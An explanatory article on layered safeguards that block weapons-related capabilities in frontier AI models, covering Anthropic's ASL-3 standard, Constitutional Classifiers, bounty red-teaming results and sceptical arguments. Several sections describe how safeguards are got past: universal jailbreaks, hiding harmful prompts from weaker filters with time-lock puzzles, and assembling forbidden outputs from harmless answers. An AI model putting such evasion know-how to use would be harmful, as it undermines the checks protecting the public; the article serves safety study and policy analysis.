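# Blocking hazardous capabilities as a condition of releasing frontier AI models

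## What it means to deploy a model with some capabilities blocked

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions in virology, and some of the knowledge that makes it useful to a vaccine laboratory would also help someone trying to make a weapon. Developers therefore release these models with safeguards, which are technical or procedural measures that keep a deployed model from helping with designated harms, chiefly biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The model's other capabilities remain available to the public. Much of what outsiders know about the stricter safeguards comes from the developers' own documents, above all those of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

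### Absent and blocked capabilities

A model with a blocked capability still has that capability. Training and filters restrict public access to it, but the underlying knowledge stays in the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. If the model had never learned enough virology to guide a beginner through a difficult procedure, no phrasing of the question would produce that guidance, and the developer would need no special protection around it.

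Developers can measure what they are holding back by running a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers without safeguards. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic listed the details that kept recurring in helpful-only answers to a hazardous question, then counted how many of them an attacker had got out of the guarded model.

A blocked capability can become available again in several ways. An attacker may find a jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards. Someone who stole the weights would have the model without its safeguards, which is why Anthropic pairs its filters with controls against theft. The developer can also change what is blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, with almost all biology queries blocked because skilled attackers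 can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

### One request, layer by layer

Someone with an undergraduate science degree might open a public chat window and ask for help with a step in making a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) still publishes its October 2024 plan for the system that would handle such a request, and its 2025 documents describe what it later built.

The first layer is the account. Anthropic gives some organisations vetted access, which exempts them from certain filters. Its staff first check that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has a record of following the usage policy. The person in the example has no such exemption, so every later layer applies.

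A classifier then scans the question. It is a separate language model that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless exchanges, and it can end the exchange. If the question gets through, perhaps because the person has disguised its purpose, the main model may still decline, since its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. Refusal training is the older defence and is weak on its own. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that widely known jailbreaks could bypass it in most AI models at the time.

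Should the model begin to answer, another classifier scores the text as it appears and can cut it off partway.

Slower classifiers review the traffic after the model has answered. They catch more because they can use more computing when no user is waiting, but they cannot retract an answer that has already been sent. In the 2024 plan, a small model would scan the traffic first and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. When it learns of a new technique, it retrains the classifiers against it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what later review finds. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company found and disrupted, in areas from cyber operations to biological misuse.

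After consulting specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Anthropic concluded that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. An attacker would have to get past the same layers of safeguards repeatedly, and each attempt would give reviewers another chance to notice. Much of the design depends on the assumption that an attacker needs many answers.

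### The ASL-3 Deployment Standard

The heavier layers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work, so developers do not apply them to every model. Instead, developers tie these layers to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. Anthropic set out its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. Each threshold had a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, or if they were above it and those safeguards were in place.

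The relevant threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons.

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 standards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold that requires them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related test tasks, including tasks on acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic could therefore no longer rule out the danger, and determining whether the model had crossed the threshold would take longer than it was willing to wait. It also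 wanted practice with the safeguards before it needed them, and it kept the option of switching them off if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard is the half of the package that deals with misuse by users; a companion standard deals with theft of the weights. Its overall target is that the safeguards make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. To show that it meets the target, Anthropic has to satisfy seven criteria:

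- **Threat modelling:** map the ways in which someone could misuse the model catastrophically, and revise the map over time.
- **Defence in depth:** build layers so that each can catch what the one before it missed.
- **Red-teaming:** show, through authorised attempts to break the system, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other available tools.
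- **Rapid remediation:** find and fix breaches promptly enough that they do not meaningfully add to an attacker's abilities.
- **Monitoring:** state in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and review performance regularly.
- **Trusted users:** decide who may have reduced safeguards, and show that other controls give equivalent assurance.
- **Third-party environments:** document how the model meets the other criteria when it runs on a partner's systems.

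The word "robust" can mean very different things. Anthropic interpreted it as requiring the company to identify the likeliest paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It argued that nobody can yet estimate the risk of AI-assisted weapons from solid statistics, so a numerical target would be false precision. It also acknowledged that one could read its policy more strictly, as requiring it to guard against unlikely paths too, or to stop every attempt on the likely ones. The argument about statistics is fair, but it still leaves the company that built the safeguards to decide what counts as enough.

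The standard leaves out a good deal, and mostly on purpose. As Anthropic explained when it announced the measures, they do not aim to stop:

- jailbreaks that work only narrowly, as opposed to universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse on most harmful questions in a domain;
- the extraction of single facts that are commonly available, such as the formula of a known nerve agent;
- harms unrelated to CBRN weapons, which puts cyber attacks outside the standard altogether.

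Even within CBRN the coverage began narrow: at launch the classifiers dealt only with biological weapons.

Leaving narrow jailbreaks and single facts out of the standard makes much more sense if an attacker needs sustained help than if a short conversation is enough. Anthropic conceded that a non-expert might get a good plan from the model in one sitting and then carry it out over months without further help. It thought this less likely and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, but said it could not hold a confident view. Anyone who thinks this scenario is realistic has reason to consider the standard too narrow, however well the classifiers perform.

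### What the 2026 rewrite changed

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) described the ASL-3 safeguards as a success, saying that the old policy had led it to build them and that it had done so at reasonable cost. But it had trouble determining whether its models had crossed the thresholds. They now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out before they end. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might not be able to meet the demands expected at higher levels under the old policy.

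The new policy therefore splits what used to be a single rule into two parts. One describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other pairs capability thresholds with the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and issues a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic can still pause development when the policy does not require it.

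The ASL-3 safeguards are still running, but Anthropic's policy is no longer organised around the if-then rule that made them binding in 2025. By May 2026 the policy had reached version 3.3. The threshold for help with known weapons is now called CB-1, for chemical and biological. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic judged that model likely to have crossed it. According to a summary of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, published on Webull, an investors' site, Anthropic is acting as though its models have crossed the threshold. The listed protections are familiar from 2025: real-time classifiers, vetted exemptions, bounties for jailbreaks and security for the weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes bounty programmes against its biological weapons classifiers that ran until September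 2026.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High in a hazard area until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risk. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders assesses the remaining risk and advises on deployment.

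This scheme covers cyber attacks, which ASL-3 does not cover. In September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model qualified because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still prepared to release it, with stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was redrafting the framework.

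Google DeepMind defines its Critical Capability Levels as thresholds at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Despite their name, they function more like OpenAI's High threshold than its Critical threshold. Anthropic regards both companies' frameworks as broadly similar to its own original framework.

### Approval on a condition

Companies make these promises and, for the most part, judge for themselves whether they have kept them. An authority could instead approve deployment in phases, say from internal use to vetted customers to the general public, allowing each phase only if the safeguards hold. If they failed, the approval would lapse or be narrowed.

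Parts of this already exist. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches outside users. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every developer show it has sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what governments would do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), goes further towards outside checks and wants legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies.

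An authority of this kind would first have to define "hold" by choosing a tolerable rate of failure, a kind of attacker, and a time limit for repairs. Requiring that nobody ever find a jailbreak would be too strict. In 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. A release that matched this forecast would soon breach a no-jailbreak condition, yet Anthropic considered it compatible with the ASL-3 standard. The authority's definition would have to fall somewhere between a no-jailbreak condition and the level of failure Anthropic accepted.

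It would also have to confirm that the safeguards are switched on. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors, about 133 million chats according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company has fixed the gap and says it found no evidence of misuse. Testing whether the classifiers resist jailbreaks would not have revealed the problem.

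Outsiders currently have little ability to check such things. Anthropic published its 2025 safeguards report with redactions and kept the details of its threat models internal. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, has been able to request an external review of the Risk Reports, but it did not request one for the August report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Even an authority with the right to see everything would face the harder problem of deciding what evidence, before and during release, would make the condition credible.

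## The case that layered safeguards can support general release

Anthropic thinks it can release powerful models to the public despite imperfect safeguards, because a dangerous user would need so much help from them. When it introduced its second generation of classifiers, the company acknowledged that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences and that jailbreaks keep evolving to exploit previously unidentified weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), describes what a non-expert would need from a model to significantly advance a weapons project. The information would have to be reliably accurate, since a beginner cannot spot the errors. The model would also have to help with the vast majority of the questions that came up, and its answers would have to be specific and highly detailed.

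On this view, safeguards that occasionally fail can still work if the failures are hard to find and repeat. Sharma and colleagues borrow the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention from James Reason's work on human error. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. An attacker who needs dozens of answers has to keep finding such gaps, and the blocked attempts leave a record. Everyone else can still use the model for chemistry homework or programming.

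Getting past the filters can also make the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It normally got 74.2% right. Under two kinds of attack that could evade Anthropic's earlier classifiers, it got 49% and 32.3%. A beginner following instructions of that quality would often go wrong without knowing it. But the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggests that someone could find another attack that reduces accuracy less.

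Some evidence also supports the claim that attackers are visible. Cunningham and colleagues separated real red-teamers from people using a bounty programme for other purposes by counting only users who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifiers. Their final system refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so somebody probing it for weaknesses would stand out. Attackers are harder to spot once they have a working jailbreak, because the classifiers no longer block their requests.

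### How Anthropic builds the classifiers

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a written list of rules, the constitution. Sharma and colleagues describe the process for the first generation:

1. Staff write down, in ordinary language, which kinds of content the classifiers should allow and which they should block. For chemical weapons, the allowed side includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The blocked side includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Spelling out what is allowed keeps the classifiers from blocking too much.
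2. A helpful-only model writes questions across all these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A further model invents new attacks. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless questions.
4. The team trains two language models on the resulting data. The input classifier judges what the user sends, and the output classifier judges what the main model writes back.

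After each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

Training the filter is awkward because each example has only one label, for the whole answer. The team first compares the estimate at every token with that label, then gradually switches to comparing the highest estimate so far, max(p₁, …, pₜ), where pₜ is the estimate at token t. This matches how the filter works, because a lower estimate later cannot restart an answer that the filter has already stopped.

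Because the classifiers' training data are generated from written rules, Anthropic can respond to a new hazard or kind of attack by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining. Sharma and colleagues also found that the classifiers generally became more robust with larger models, more training data and more varied rewriting. This gives developers some reason to hope the filters can improve along with the models they protect.

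### What the first generation withstood

Anthropic's two main results for the first generation come from different systems. Human testers attacked a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against CBRN questions. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 were active. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

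None of their 113 reports did, even when graders required only half the detail a helpful-only model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When graders required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their submissions. Sharma and colleagues thought that many of the best-scoring attempts had exploited the grading more than the safeguards, for instance with very long answers that earned points through their length.

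The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too strict for a real product. The bounty therefore showed that the method could hold off motivated outsiders, but not whether it could do so while refusing few enough ordinary requests for the public to accept.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Without classifiers, 86% of them succeeded against Claude. With classifiers, 4.4% did, and refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. Unlike the prototype, this system is usable, but a fixed set of prompts is easier to block than a person who can see what failed and try something else.

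In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a version of Claude guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the task and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

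Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers against any technique it found. Both points are fair, but the participants had only a week, and a determined group could spend far longer.

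### Reading the question and the answer together

In further testing, Anthropic's researchers found that both first-generation classifiers could miss harm that was clear only when the question and answer were read together. This was because the input classifier checked only the question and the output classifier checked only the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an *exchange classifier*. It first judges the question alone, then keeps judging the answer in light of the question as the main model writes. It was more robust than the pair but used 50% more compute.

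To reduce the cost, they arranged the classifiers in a *cascade*, in which a small classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, as in Anthropic's 2024 plan for later review. The small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can flag too many exchanges without annoying users. It passed on about 10% of traffic.

The last addition was the *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that works on the main model's internal activity. As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

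p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the activations, W is the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation.

Two changes to training made the probe much better. The researchers averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not get a whole exchange flagged. They also gave the most weight to the parts of an exchange that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Harmful exchanges often start harmlessly, and without this weighting the probe would have learned to treat harmless openings as suspect.

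The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack the systems through a bounty programme. Each campaign set eight target questions, all about CBRN hazards. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that answered at least six of the eight with half or more of the detail that an unguarded model would give. They compared four designs:

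| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of more than 1,700 hours covers only the final system, for which the researchers estimated 1,736 hours from usage logs. For the other three designs, they give query counts but no total hours. They also report development times for some of the successful attacks: an average of 27 hours for the four that got the older design to answer every question, 100 hours for the one against the exchange classifier, and 30 hours for the one that exposed the final system's single high-risk vulnerability.

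Reading the question and answer together seems to have helped, since the rate fell by more than half at that step. The later comparisons are harder to interpret. Before testing the cascade and the final system, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. The designs also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference to the first comparison. With only one or two successes against some designs, small differences in the rates could be due to chance.

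Their main claim is that no red-teamer found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. They do not claim that no such jailbreak exists, and they say that regular testing by people remains essential.

The two-stage cascade shows why that caution is warranted. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the cascade as the production-grade system and states that no attack on it drew out detailed answers to all eight questions. In a footnote to the longer paper, however, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had found none in 569,000 queries. Testing of the final system also found no universal jailbreak, after about a third as many queries. That is encouraging, but a more skilled team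 might well find one.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI makes a similar argument and spreads its layers over more of a model's life. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI describes "defense in depth" from training to release and names four kinds of protection:

- alignment, which means getting the model itself to behave as intended;
- sandboxing, which confines it to an isolated environment;
- safeguards that block harmful activity;
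- monitoring.

OpenAI's account separately covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. Sandboxing belongs mainly to research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI trains the models in environments with no internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. For external deployment, OpenAI's stated aim is to protect against both misuse and misalignment "at scale". Misalignment here means the model itself acting against its developer's intentions, which is not the main danger Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers address.

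OpenAI's blocking safeguards for biology have worked in two stages since at least 2025. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's own documents, report that a fast classifier first checks whether content is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines whatever is. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead of a topic. OpenAI's approach should be harder to evade by disguising a dangerous biology question as a harmless one, because harmless biology questions also go to the second stage, so an attacker would have to hide the subject altogether.

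OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives a more recent account of how the company layers its safeguards. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can copy some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI counters this with adversarial testing, model training, classifiers, restrictions on its programming interface and investigations of coordinated attempts. The company says its updated safeguards are closer to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity.

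In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning that a model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. The test did not measure how well OpenAI blocks help with weapons or cyber attacks.

OpenAI's leaders decide whether the layers together provide enough protection. They can accept or reject the internal safety group's advice on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

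### When layers multiply protection

Suppose three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one request in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing, and one request in ten still gets through. Anyone judging layered safeguards therefore needs to know how much each layer catches of what the others miss.

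Sharma and colleagues came close to measuring this by testing a sample of prompts from the first bounty as they added one layer at a time. The helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. This figure is low probably because participants had often altered the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Refusal training reduced it to about 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training therefore stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of those that had got past the earlier layers.

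Results from the second generation suggest that a layer is more useful when its errors differ from those of the existing layers. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts were not in the training data. Two classifiers that both read the text tended to make similar judgements, and combining them helped only modestly. The probe agreed less closely with the text classifiers, and combining it with one of them gave the lowest attack success rate. This is likely because the probe uses the main model's activations, so it misses different attacks. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the same data they used for the test, which slightly overstates the benefit, although an equal mix did almost as well.

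A cascade does not multiply protection in this way, because the second classifier examines only the exchanges that the first one flags. An attacker has to beat only the first, rather than both as when either classifier can block any exchange. Cascades are meant to save computation. Anthropic compensates for the weakness by setting the first threshold low. The probe in its final system sends on roughly a hundred times as much traffic for further checking as the system ends up refusing. Counting a system's classifiers can therefore be misleading unless one also knows how they are connected.

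### When they fail together

Several kinds of failure can defeat all of the filters at once. One is a gap in the rules. Anthropic's classifiers and probe are trained on data that the same process generates from a constitution, so if the constitution omits a dangerous subject, every filter is likely to miss it, and adding more filters of the same kind would not help.

Safeguards that judge each request separately could miss a harmful project if none of its requests looked harmful alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's existing automated safeguards work this way, including those for business customers whose data it does not keep. OpenAI is adding a system that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company a limited warning without showing its staff the content.

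Ordinary software faults can be just as damaging. In the first bounty, a programming error caused what appeared to be a universal jailbreak in one report, by letting through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, and concluded that developers must test the system end to end. The contractor traffic that Anthropic left unfiltered until April 2026 is a larger case of the same problem, since no classifier, however accurate, can block traffic that never reaches it.

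The bounty results avoid part of this difficulty. Participants attacked a complete system, so a method that exploited a weakness shared by every filter would have counted as a success, and the final figure does not depend on assuming that the layers are independent. This is the developers' best evidence, and it is better than multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. The results still apply only to the participants and the questions they received. Sharma and colleagues note that they tested a chatbot with preset questions, which leaves open how classifiers would perform in other settings. Neither generation's bounty covered cyber attacks.

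The argument also depends on independence between the steps of a weapons project. Sharma and colleagues treat such a project as a series of equally difficult steps, each requiring an answer from the AI model, and assume that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. They give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the best red-teamer's six out of ten, and a 40% chance of a partial one. If every step required a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance of completing twenty would be about 0.004%. The researchers present this calculation as an illustration, and it suggests that safeguards could reduce the danger from long projects by several orders of magnitude.

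The bounty showed that some steps would be harder than others. With half detail as the threshold, the hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than thirty. How much protection this gives depends on whether the answers that are hardest to extract are the ones an attacker cannot find elsewhere.

A universal jailbreak undermines the calculation much more, because an attacker who gets the first answer will probably get the others. If one attacker in twenty had a fully reliable universal jailbreak, about 5% of attackers would complete the project whether it had ten steps or twenty, so its length, the most important factor in the original calculation, would hardly matter.

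The case for general release is therefore strong for long projects, but it becomes much weaker once a universal jailbreak is available. Anthropic's 2025 forecast allowed for days when one would be publicly known. On those days, the public's protection would depend largely on how soon the company noticed and fixed the problem.

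## The case that safeguards which can be broken are no boundary

Sceptics argue that an authority that approves a model on condition that its safeguards hold in effect approves the unguarded model too, because somebody will eventually break them. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, credits targeted investment with improving some safeguards, but he said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, "They're all still vulnerable". Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) go further in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, calling robustness to jailbreaks "fundamentally insufficient" for safety.

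### Why one working jailbreak may be enough

The sceptics' case has four premises, and someone could accept some of them without the others.

*An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, so the defender must stop them all.* If each attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, that chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. A single answer is little use to a non-expert who needs dozens, but a universal jailbreak can supply them all, so the attacker's goal is to find one. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

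*People can share a working jailbreak*, so only the first user has to search for it. Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research organisation FAR.AI, cites a Cambridge study of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with Gleave, the group used language models for help with explosives, and its cells trained one another to jailbreak the models. The notes rely on press coverage of the study, so the evidence is second-hand. If it is right, people with a motive can get a jailbreak without the skill to find one.

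*Nobody can take back information once a model has released it.* A developer can block a jailbreak, but the attacker keeps the answers already obtained. The fix still helps if the attacker needs more answers, but it comes too late if the plan is already complete. Gleave thinks biology is harder to defend than computing in this respect, because people can patch vulnerable software but can't rewrite the human genome to resist viruses.

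*A developer may not learn of every jailbreak.* Bounty hunters report the jailbreaks they find, but attackers have good reason to keep theirs secret. The podcast notes compare jailbreaks to zero-days, which are security flaws that the software maker doesn't yet know about and that remain valuable only while secret. A clean test record can therefore mislead, as it did with Anthropic's two-stage cascade, where the bounty programme missed universal jailbreaks that other expert testers found.

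The premises about sharing and secrecy are in some tension. A jailbreak that spreads through public forums will probably reach the developer too, while one that stays secret helps only the few people who have it. Having so few users would limit the damage from most crimes, but a few people could be enough for a biological attack.

### What the theorems about filters prove

Some computer scientists have tried to show that better engineering could never close every gap. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider an untrusted model behind a filter that reads each prompt and rejects the dangerous ones. The filter must let ordinary prompts through, and it runs on much less computing power than the model. They consider this limit realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be made safe.

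Their proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. In the version they use, the key to the message comes from calculating

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large primes, r is a random number and t sets the delay. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Anyone else has to square r, then square the result, and so on, t times. Extra machines do not help, because each step needs the result of the one before. If the model can run t steps but the filter cannot, the model can decode a message that looks like random noise to the filter.

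From this, Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The theorem needs three things to be true:

- time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography but unproven;
- the filter has much less computing than the model;
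- the filter cannot see the model's internal workings.

Ball and colleagues also prove only that a model exists for which filtering fails. They construct such a model and concede that its behaviour may be "contrived". They do not show that any commercial model behaves this way or estimate how much time or money an attack would take. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to every system that relies on filters, which is more than the theorem establishes. Greg Gluch, one of the researchers, also reads it broadly. He told the magazine that they had started from the question "Can we align [language models] externally without understanding how they work inside?" and that the answer was no.

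Anthropic's current system only partly fits these assumptions. Its text classifier comes from a smaller model than the one it guards, so it has less computing power. But its linear probe reads the main model's activations, so the theorem does not apply to the probe, though it could still be insecure. There is some evidence that the gap in computing power matters in practice. According to Quanta Magazine, Jaiden Fairoze of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues took inspiration from the theorem and got past the filters on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok without using cryptography.

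Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter checking the model's answers can fail, even with more computing power than the model, if harmfulness is very hard to recognise. Where harm is easy to recognise, they say, such a filter is trivial to build. Instructions clear enough for a beginner to follow are probably closer to the easy case, unless the attacker has made the model disguise them.

Two later papers find related limits on safeguards and state how far their results extend. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach a model through material it processes. Its theorems apply to protective layers that preserve the model's usefulness and respond smoothly to small changes in the input. They do not cover combinations of defences, human oversight or filters with abrupt cut-offs, so they do not seem to apply to a classifier that stops an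 answer at a fixed threshold. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) concludes that nobody can guarantee a perfect guardrail in general, even with another language model as the guard. It adds that developers can enforce particular policies exactly, and that the proof does not show that guardrails are ineffective.

These theorems could give an authority good reason to reject any promise that a filter will catch everything, but they don't help it choose between a filter that takes an hour to beat and one that takes a year.

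### Harmless answers that add up

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that someone can assemble a forbidden output from answers the model is allowed to give, such as a malicious program from ordinary functions. To prevent this, a filter that judges each answer separately would have to refuse ordinary requests as well, which would make the model much less useful.

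The argument assumes that the attacker knows how the parts fit together, or can learn this from the model too. This is more plausible for an expert than for the person with basic training described in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that access controls and user monitoring can reduce the risk. They want developers to treat it as a computer security problem, because practitioners in that field are used to managing risks they cannot eliminate.

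The same paper applies Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, under which no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it will behave in a forbidden way. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real ones. This weakens its force against filters that look for malicious code, although checking real programs is still very hard.

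The 2024 paper tries to measure how much a set of harmless-looking answers gives away. It scores the leak as

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before consulting the guarded model, and p₁ is the confidence afterwards. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 2, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores about 0.02. Confidence grows ninefold in both cases, but only in the first does the attacker end up nearly sure.

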